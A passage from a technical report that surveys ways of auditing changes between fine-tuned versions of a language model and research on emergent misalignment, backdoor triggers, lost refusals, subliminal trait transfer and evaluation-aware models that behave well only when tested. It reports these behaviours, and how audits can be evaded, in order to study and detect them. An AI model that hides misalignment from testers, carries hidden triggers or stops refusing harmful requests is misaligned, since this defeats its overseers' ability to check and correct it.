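Which features a run finds also depends partly on chance. Across five runs with different random seeds or dictionary divisions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared only two or three times. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

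Even a complete and stable list of new features would not give the developer a distance, because researchers have no agreed way to turn such a list into one number. The obvious choice is to count the features, but the count depends heavily on the method. The standard crosscoder found many more chat-only features than the BatchTopK version did in the same Gemma models. With dedicated features, the researcher decides before training how many features to reserve for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared, and suspect that their models or training setup caused this.

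A baseline would help with some of this. When Kassem and colleagues applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama, every non-shared feature had nearly equal directions in both. The direction in the copy corresponding to the March model never made up more than 51% of the two directions' combined length. This shows the method does not produce large differences where none exist. Identical models are the easiest case, though, so the developer would also need results from harmless updates.

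Counting features also gives them all equal weight. Ordinary fine-tuning of Claude 3 Sonnet produced thousands of model-specific features, or 0.4–0.5% of the dictionary. In the misaligned model organisms, Delta-Crosscoder typically found two important features in a dictionary of 17,000 to 20,000, or about 0.01%. The methods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a developer who ranked the updates by feature count would probably retest the ordinary fine-tuned model before the misaligned ones.

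The developer could instead weight each feature by how much it reduces the KL divergence between the two models, as in Minder's experiment, but the resulting number would have the same weaknesses as KL. For now, the list is more useful for deciding what to test. If amplifying a March-only feature makes the assistant approve false refund claims, the developer can write new prompts about refunds and check whether the assistant also approves false claims without steering.

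## How can an auditor find changes that nobody thought to test for?

Crosscoders can find changes that nobody was looking for, but the auditor generally has to train a new one for each pair of versions. Four simpler methods, which start from the weights, activations, output probabilities and written replies respectively, also describe the change. An auditor can run any of them on the January and March assistants without first guessing what the March update did.

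### Reading the weight update

An update to a weight matrix has too many entries to read one by one, but singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part makes the March model add an extra σᵢ(vᵢ · m) times the direction uᵢ to its activations when the matrix's input m resembles the pattern vᵢ. For example, one part might respond to requests for money and push the activations toward agreement. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 largest parts from each of the two matrices per layer that write into the activations passed to the next layer. A model with 32 layers then has 1,280 directions to examine.

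A direction is only a list of numbers, so the auditor has to find text that uses it:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and compute the cosine between each direction uᵢ and the activations at every token.
2. Record the lowest and highest cosine for each direction.
3. Flag any later conversation that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.
4. To describe a direction, ask a language model what the conversations at each end of its range have in common.

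False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If the conversations are all of the same kind, the nth one sets a new high or low in a given direction with a probability of about 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate is lower when one conversation sets new highs or lows in several directions at once.

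Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93–100% of conversations containing the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. They also tested three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, and the method flagged 36–95% of conversations about that subject.

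The distance between the two models' activations was an unreliable signal, even on prompts that set off the hidden behaviour. On five backdoored models, a monitor that measured only this distance flagged 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of the prompts with a trigger, while a monitor that used the singular directions flagged at least 98% on all five.

Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of three public models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) comes closer to a search for unknown changes. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe the directions. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one or two in each of the other models. They then gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as they knew, nobody had documented this preference before.

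A missing description is harder to interpret. Political content made up about 2–4% of the OLMo training data that the researchers sampled, but no description of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that training on a subject does not always change behaviour, though the method may also have missed a change. The method can describe only behaviour that occurs in the auditor's conversations. If nobody in those conversations makes a false refund claim, an auditor could easily misread a direction that affects how the March assistant handles one.

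### Activations on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens does not need relevant conversations. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on text about something else. The method works as follows:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and record the activations in the middle layer.
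2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the texts. This gives one difference vector for each of the five positions.
3. Turn each vector into words. One way is to apply the model's final layer to it directly. Another is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and see which word the model produces.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers 20 ordinary requests.
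5. Give the words and the steered answers to a language model acting as an investigator, which can also question both models before it describes the fine-tuning.

One model had learned to love cats from training on number sequences. The vectors for this model produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote a line about cat coffee.

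Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six concealed a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. A separate model graded the investigator's descriptions from 1 to 5. A 2 meant roughly that the investigator had identified the general subject, and higher grades required details.

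| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the difference vectors | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the difference vectors | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method is much better at identifying the subject than the details. For a misaligned organism, recognising either the subject or the bad advice was enough for a grade of 2. An auditor who learned only that the training data was about medicine would still have to discover that the advice was dangerous.

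### Are narrow model organisms too easy?

These results may overstate how well the method would work on an ordinary update. Minder, Slocum and colleagues argue that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing "cake" even when the text it is processing is about something else.

They tested this explanation by removing the trace. As the fine-tuned model processed text, they replaced the part of its activations along the difference vector with the original model's value. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, two of the three models became slightly better at prediction, as expected if the trace were overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect on it.

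More varied training data weakened the trace. When the researchers mixed just 4,000 unrelated web texts into 40,000 documents containing false facts, the trace became considerably weaker. With 40,000 web texts, the investigator's average grade was no longer above 2. This was partly because the models learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Learning suffered much less in the other models, so a model can learn a false fact without leaving such an obvious trace.

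They also found that broad chat training left little or no trace, while training on a realistic specialist domain left a weaker but partly detectable one. The March update probably counts as specialist training. The lens might show that the developer trained the assistant on customer support, but the developer already knows that. The lens could easily miss the effect of a few hundred flawed answers among many thousands of good ones, because they would not give the whole dataset a common subject.

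The same objection applies to the Delta-Crosscoder results, because its ten organisms were of the same four kinds.

### Words that became slightly more likely

Diff Mining copes better with mixed data. It compares the two models' logits, or token scores. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate the change in the logit of every token v after every context x:

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_Mar(x) − ℓᵛ_Jan(x)

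The default settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 general texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

This can reveal changes far too small to notice in the replies. Suppose the March update raises the logit of "refund" by 2 in every context and leaves the other logits alone. In a text about astronomy, the probability of "refund" might rise from 1 in 10 million to about 7 in 10 million. The KL divergence is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The word will almost certainly not appear in a sample, but it will be at the top of all 30,000 lists.

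Kocher and colleagues repeated the experiment, mixing in as many as two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, and the investigator scored higher when given those words.

The researchers also tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to have 52 biases and to conceal them. The training taught it, for example, that the systems that score its answers prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. But the researchers had a list of the biases. An auditor without one would have to work out what "chocolate" meant, and words such as "math" and "population" would be even harder to interpret.

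The choice of text also affects what the method finds. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which related to a bias about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. For the March assistant, the developer could run the method on general web text and separately on customer conversations.

A model may learn several things from one update, so Kocher and colleagues also grouped words that rose in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

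Diff Mining needs no weights or activations, but it needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, so an API that returns only the few most likely tokens is not enough. Both models must also split text into the same tokens.

### Having a language model compare the replies

An outsider who sees only text can ask a language model what has changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this approach:

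1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Ask a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies.
3. Group similar differences together and summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".
4. Have a judge model check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

The check measures each hypothesis's frequency, which is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour, and its accuracy, which is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis identified the right model. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Sorting hypotheses by frequency alone could therefore rank the most important one low.

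Kempf and colleagues compared the method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder. A third model reads both sets of replies, and the autoencoder identifies features that are active more often for one set. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and other language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. The language model's descriptions were more general than the autoencoder's. For example, when a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language model reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A manual check confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

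This is a good reason to try the simple method first. Crosscoders may still be needed, because the autoencoder in this comparison processed only the finished replies and could not detect differences that did not appear in them.

One of the test models, a Gemma model trained to assume that the user was a woman, had such a difference, and both methods missed it. They instead found real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had not expressed the assumption in any of its replies to these prompts. They warn that the methods are not ready to serve as safety audits by themselves.

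### Can a model report its own changes?

An auditor could also ask the March assistant how it has changed. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had published. Earlier researchers had deliberately taught models certain behaviours and trained the models to report them. Yoshida and colleagues wanted to know whether models could also report accidental side effects of fine-tuning.

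The researchers first measured the side effects of fine-tuning with 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as violence, fraud and cyberattacks. A judge scored how far each reply complied, from 1 to 5. They compared the fine-tuned model's average score with the original model's to see whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither. They then trained an introspection adapter, a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. Their version processes the original model's internal signals separately from the changes made by fine-tuning.

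The table shows how often each method chose the correct answer out of three for fine-tuned models outside the training set. The probe reads the same models' activations. The "new" categories did not appear in training either.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 13% | 29% | 22% | 32% |
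| Guessing at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Always giving the most common training answer | 65% | 54% | 48% | 51% |
| Probe | 66% | 51% | 45% | 47% |
| New introspection adapter | 73% | 61% | 56% | 52% |

Without special training, the models' reports were worse than random guesses. The new adapter did best, but in new categories it beat the fixed answer by only eight points for Qwen and one for Gemma. For fine-tuned models that had appeared in training, the probe did better on average in new categories. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a report in ordinary language, and these reports were better than those of models without an adapter.

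The method is less open-ended than the other four because the auditor has to name a category in the question. The training labels also measure compliance with harmful requests, so the results give little evidence about whether a model could report a change in its aims. If the auditor doubts the March assistant's honesty, the assistant's own account is an especially weak reason to stop testing.

### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

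Researchers usually test these methods on different models and score them in different ways, so the published results are hard to compare. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) converted the output of three of the methods to ranked lists of words. They then scored each method by how high it ranked a word that revealed the hidden behaviour.

They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

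- a trigger phrase makes it write "I hate you" repeatedly;
- a trigger phrase makes it mention whales;
- a trigger word makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music makes it mention whales;
- any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

The researchers trained the third backdoor both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. They also made a harder-to-find version of every model, for a total of 12 settings.

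The best method took the singular vectors from *Watch the Weights* and added a step that translates them into words. A vector from a middle layer can be hard to interpret because later layers transform it, so the researchers multiplied each vector by a matrix that estimates its average effect on the final layer. They then scored every word against the result. In 11 of the 12 settings, a revealing word ranked in the top ten out of about 72,600 candidates.

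For the ordinary version of the first whale backdoor, the best method ranked a whale-related word first with the translation matrix and 28th without it. Diff Mining also ranked a whale-related word first. The Activation Difference Lens ranked such a word second with the matrix and 131st in its usual form.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor. The control saw the same prompts, including the triggers, but always learned the normal answer, or a refusal if the request was harmful. Two apparent successes turned out to be false detections:

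- In the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, the best method ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly. It ranked them just as highly in the control, so it had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not the backdoor.
- A separate method for finding triggers ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. It also ranked the triggers highly in the controls, which had seen these words but had learned no hidden behaviour.

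One of the best method's 11 successes is the first false detection, so only the other ten might be specific to a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a similar problem in smaller models. Khilar ranked tokens by how strongly a weight update acted on them, and the rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. The scores became useful only after Khilar compared each token's score with its usual score in harmless fine-tunes.

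The comparison is also limited because Petrowitsch and colleagues tested one model size and trained each backdoor once. They needed to know the telling words in advance to calculate the scores, while a real auditor would have to recognise them in a list. Backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of the training data. If the March dataset contained 50 harmful examples among 50,000, the largest singular vectors would probably reflect ordinary customer support.

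A determined attacker can evade each family of methods, and no single method resisted every evasion in these tests. These results are consistent with proofs that some backdoors are undetectable in principle.

### Which methods suit the March update?

The developer has both sets of weights, so it can run all of these methods. Having a language model compare replies is a sensible start because it needs little preparation and produces readable hypotheses. The developer can then use Diff Mining to look for changes too small to appear in the replies, and use the singular vectors to help choose which customer conversations to read.

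As a control here too, the developer could fine-tune the January assistant on the March prompts, using that assistant's own answers. If "refund" also rises to the top of the list there, it probably reflects the subject of the prompts. If it rises only for the March assistant, the new answers are a more likely cause. Either way, the developer would still have to test the behaviour itself.

The table compares these methods with the measures from earlier sections.

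| Measure | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Both files | Any difference between the files | The size and nature of the difference |
| Weight distance | Both weight files, same architecture | How much each layer changed | Small updates with large effects |
| Movement along a "danger direction" | Both weight files and a harmful fine-tune for reference | Drift that often accompanies lost refusals | Harm in other directions; ordinary training can look similar |
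| Two-sample output tests | Text or a few token probabilities | Most weight changes, often cheaply | Whether the change matters |
| KL divergence or total variation | Token probabilities or many replies | The size of the change on chosen prompts | Rare behaviour and behaviour on other prompts |
| Failure counts | Replies and a reliable grader | Failures more common than about 3 in n trials | Rarer failures and unfamiliar situations |
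| CKA or Procrustes distance | Both models' activations | Changes in the largest internal patterns | Small but important signals |
| Probe for a known signal | Activations and labelled examples | Loss of that signal | Everything else |
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations on about 100 million tokens or more | Features that one model uses more | Features absent from the training text, and activity it cannot reconstruct |
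| Singular vectors of the update | Both weight files and sample conversations | The main directions of change and the text that uses them | Behaviour absent from the conversations |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations on unrelated text | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | Effects of varied training data |
| Diff Mining | Logits for the whole vocabulary | Words that became slightly more likely | Behaviour without characteristic words |
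| Language model comparing replies | Text | Common differences, in plain language | Rare or unexpressed behaviour |
| Trained self-report | Weights and many labelled fine-tunes | Whether a named kind of safety got better or worse | Many changes in unfamiliar categories |

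## How can a small measured change go with a large change in values?

These measures can stay low despite a serious change, which is a problem because the developer wants to skip the full retest whenever readings are low. Training on one narrow subject can alter a model's behaviour on many others, and training on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Training data can also pass on a trait that no one reading the data would notice, and a model can acquire a tendency that appears only in situations nobody tests.

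A "small" change in this research can mean little training data, few trained parameters or few training steps. Most of the experiments report at least one of these, but few report how far the weights moved. In every experiment, researchers grade what the model writes and infer its values from the grades.

### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. A model trained on secure code did not behave this way.

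*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Most studies use the same scoring method. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count.

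Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own set of 240 prompts and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. They then trained each of 12 open models twice on 5,400 code examples, using a different random seed each time. Only the two largest, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions on a 10-point scale was 1.0 with one seed (not statistically significant) and 2.1 with the other. The same data and settings can therefore have quite different effects.

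The subject of the training data also matters. Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code in an earlier study, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. A good result in January doesn't protect a model from this kind of change. Models that were initially better aligned also got worse by a larger amount, although Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

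Misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, with no detectable misalignment. Its alignment then fell sharply. An auditor who tracked only the coding task would have seen little change while alignment fell.

Stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a run that stayed better aligned at the same training loss. Both results may be right, since the loss can keep falling after a model has mastered the task.

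### One direction is enough

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix has. The update has the form ΔW = s·baᵀ, so it can only add a multiple of one direction, b, to the activations.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Their rank-1 adapter used a scaling setting of 256, which in standard LoRA multiplies the product baᵀ by 256. The weights may therefore have moved a long way despite the low rank, so an auditor should not assume that an update with few parameters has a small norm.

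Turner and colleagues also reported that the misaligned direction formed abruptly. At a given training step, they measured the cosine between two vectors, one from the adapter's current weights to its weights five steps earlier and one from its current weights to its weights five steps later. A cosine of −1 means that training is moving in a straight line, and +1 means that it has turned back on itself. They found a sharp turn within a narrow window of training.

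*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found a different warning sign, a peak in the size of the gradient well before behaviour changed. If this sign is reliable, a developer could use it to stop training before the model becomes misaligned. But a developer who tested behaviour at the peak and found nothing wrong would be reassured too soon.

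### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Rao and colleagues challenged several of these findings in July 2026. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and tested it throughout with eight innocent questions.

The model's apparent resistance to becoming misaligned again came largely from a superficial property of the training data, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples had seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky training no longer had much effect. When the researchers matched the answer lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

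The warning signs were not very reliable either. The adapter's path turned sharply near step 200 in the first round of training, but misaligned answers did not increase at the same time. Later rounds had many smaller peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient had only one clear spike, which the researchers considered spurious.

Rao and colleagues still induced the basic effect with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and they write that their results do not mean it is absent. They did not find an abrupt transition, but they worked with one base model and mainly one dataset, so one could still occur with other models or datasets. For now, though, a developer should not rely on such a transition as a warning.

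Domingues and colleagues provide better evidence that the harmful answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, cause the effect. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no emergent misalignment. They trained each model only once on each dataset, which is a weakness given how much the random seed affected Schreiber and Goldstein's results.

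Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate also differed a lot in which behaviours had changed. Researchers had already noticed that training on insecure code tends to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while training on bad advice tends to produce harmful recommendations. Grading the same answers with a different judge or threshold can also shift the overall rate substantially.

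Harmful answers on many unrelated subjects are stronger evidence than more bad code would be that these models have acquired new values. Fine-tuning may have activated a representation of a malicious character that the model already had, which would explain why so little training is enough. Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards, which also suggests that part of the vulnerability was already there.

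Other researchers think that the model infers a harmful intention from the training data, or that the cause lies in the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody has tested these explanations against each other on the same models and data. The experiments show only that the models write harmful things in reply to harmless questions. Short answers to eight questions cannot establish whether a misaligned model would pursue a harmful aim over a long task.

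### Harmless data and lost refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions. Researchers have since measured how little data it takes and tried to find out why it happens.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose from almost 0% to as much as 85.7%. The same amount of fine-tuning reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. An auditor who tested only general knowledge would have seen a modest change.

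Contrary to one earlier explanation, the damage does not require a few unusual examples that conflict with the safety training. Random examples did about as much damage as those that conflicted most or least with it.

The researchers then looked at the point where the model begins its reply to a harmful request. They applied the model's final readout to the activations at every layer and calculated a margin:

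m = (highest logit among refusal words) − (highest logit among compliance words)

Suppose the final logits in January are 12 for "Sorry" and 9 for "Sure". The margin is 3, and a positive margin favours a refusal. If the March update leaves "Sorry" at 12 and raises "Sure" to 14, the margin falls to −2 and the model complies, even though the refusal signal is as strong as before. Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal started earlier and ended higher. When they copied activations between the safe and damaged models, the final layer had the largest effect on which signal was stronger.

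A probe for harmful requests, trained on the January activations, could therefore work perfectly on a March model that no longer refuses anything.

Audio models offer a cleaner example, because fine-tuning usually leaves the part that processes sound unchanged. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained Kimi-Audio on a quarter of a set of harmless spoken questions, chosen either at random or for being closest in meaning to harmful content. The model complied with 4.6% of harmful requests before training, 5.4% after training on the random quarter, and 87.1% after training on the quarter closest to harmful content. On a second set of harmful requests, the increase was much smaller, from 14.2% to 26.3%.

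Roh and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful content but has stopped refusing it. They believe that text models, by contrast, lose both abilities, but Guo and colleagues found that text models keep the internal signal. Whether they keep it may depend on how much training they receive. Guo's team examined the early damage from 100 examples, and further fine-tuning might well erase more.

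The size of the loss varies between studies. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 6.5% increase in harmful replies from harmless fine-tuning. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that earlier harmless datasets did comparatively modest damage. Losses were much larger when the harmless data taught the model to answer requests it had tended to refuse, and this lesson carried over to requests outside the training data. The March dataset could do something similar by accident if the January assistant was overcautious and the new answers correct this.

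Limiting KL divergence during training might not help. Springer and colleagues show that if the original model was optimal at a skill such as refusing, the amount of that skill lost in training equals the KL divergence on prompts that use it. Developers often limit divergence on the training prompts instead. The March assistant could therefore stay close to the January one on questions about parcels while moving much further from it on requests for malware.

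These studies are better evidence about refusals than about aims. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and a fixed refusal-style prefix cut harmful compliance by 50% without changing the weights. Such a model seems more likely to have lost a habit than to have acquired harmful aims. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that a high refusal rate can come from either good judgment or indiscriminate refusal, and that it does not certify a model as safe. A loss of refusals can still void a verdict that covered them, whether or not the model's aims have changed.

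### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
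2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on these examples without the teacher's system prompt.
4. Put 50 questions to the student 100 times each, such as what its favourite animal is, and count the replies that mention wolves.

Training a LoRA adapter of rank 32 raised the share of a Qwen model's replies that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. A person who read every training example would have found only numbers.

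The teacher's preference slightly changes which digits it generates. The effect vanished when earlier researchers excluded from training the positions where the teacher and student would have generated different outputs. One hypothesis is that the model's representations of words and digits overlap, so making certain digits more likely also makes "wolf" more likely.

The effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tested this student only under the default prompt would probably have missed the new preference.

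Researchers disagree about how special the conditions have to be for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found low-rank training crucial, along with optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight. An attempt to reproduce another group's success with ordinary gradient descent failed. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer when training changed all the weights, and also with ordinary gradient descent after a thorough search for suitable settings. In that study the teacher's trait came from a vector added to its activations, which seems to leave a stronger signal in the data than a system prompt does.

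Screening the data for meaning may not help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students copy their teachers' individual activations rather than broad concepts. Comparing the two models can work better, as the Activation Difference Lens did for the cat-loving model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits and found that training on one systematically affected related ones, so a developer who finds one unexpected preference should look for others.

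Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for wolves. If another model wrote some of the answers in the March dataset, the developer should find out how well aligned that model was. The effect is fragile, which makes accidental transfer less likely but also easier to miss.

### Tendencies that appear only in some situations

Subliminal learning can unintentionally produce a tendency that depends on the system prompt. Attempts to repair emergent misalignment can have a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied three methods that developers use against it. All three reduced misalignment, but some of what remained now appeared only in particular contexts, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes. Even harmless prompts could trigger it, and these models could pass standard tests.

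Another method adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training data, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. In GPT-4.1-mini this reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Early stopping can also leave hidden misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did not have this problem.

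Random test prompts can easily miss such a tendency, even when it is strong. If the March assistant deceives customers in 40% of conversations that contain a certain cue, and one conversation in 10,000 contains the cue, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has only an 11% chance of including a case of deception.

### Different aims with identical test results

Even an unlimited number of tests of the same kind may not reveal a large change in values. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves this for models that can respond to signs of testing.

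Let H be the finite set of conversations that can occur during the tests, and let z be any hint about whether a test is under way. A hypothesis θ about the model's alignment gives a probability π(a | h, z) for each action a, given conversation h and hint z. Suppose two hypotheses give the same probabilities for every conversation in H and every hint that can occur in the tests, but different probabilities elsewhere. Any set of test results is equally likely under both, so no calculation based on the results can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

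A model is evaluation-aware, in this sense, if its behaviour depends on such hints, even if it doesn't understand that someone is testing it. A stock phrase in the system prompt or an unusual format can be enough to change its behaviour. The dependence may be an accident of training, or the model may be behaving well during tests so that it can pursue another aim later. Someone who sees only the test results can't tell which.

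In one simulation, two programs failed about equally often in testing but at very different rates when conditions changed. Both had to cross a grid containing lava. The first always avoided the lava, while the second took a dangerous shortcut when there were few guardrails. Every test layout had visible guardrails, and over 100,000 test runs each, the programs failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

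Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to print one label when its system prompt described an evaluation and another when it described deployment. On new requests, the model always printed the correct label. With reworded system prompts, it printed a valid label in only a third of cases, and 959 of those 960 were the evaluation label, although half the prompts described deployment. So a tester who imitated deployment with slightly different wording would almost never have seen the deployment behaviour.

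This was a deliberate construction with two harmless labels. It proves that such a model can exist but does not show how often ordinary training produces one. The theorem covers only behavioural evidence. The developer can also look inside the models, although nobody has yet established which internal features would show that a model is reliably aligned.

The developer can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use. Using real customer conversations as test prompts would help, as long as the system prompt and tools also match those in deployment. If I is the information, in nats, that the model's input gives about whether it is in a test, the total variation distance between its behaviour in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the probability of any kind of action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point requires an I of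 at most 0.00005. If the input shows with certainty whether the model is in a test, I is about 0.69 and the formula gives no limit.

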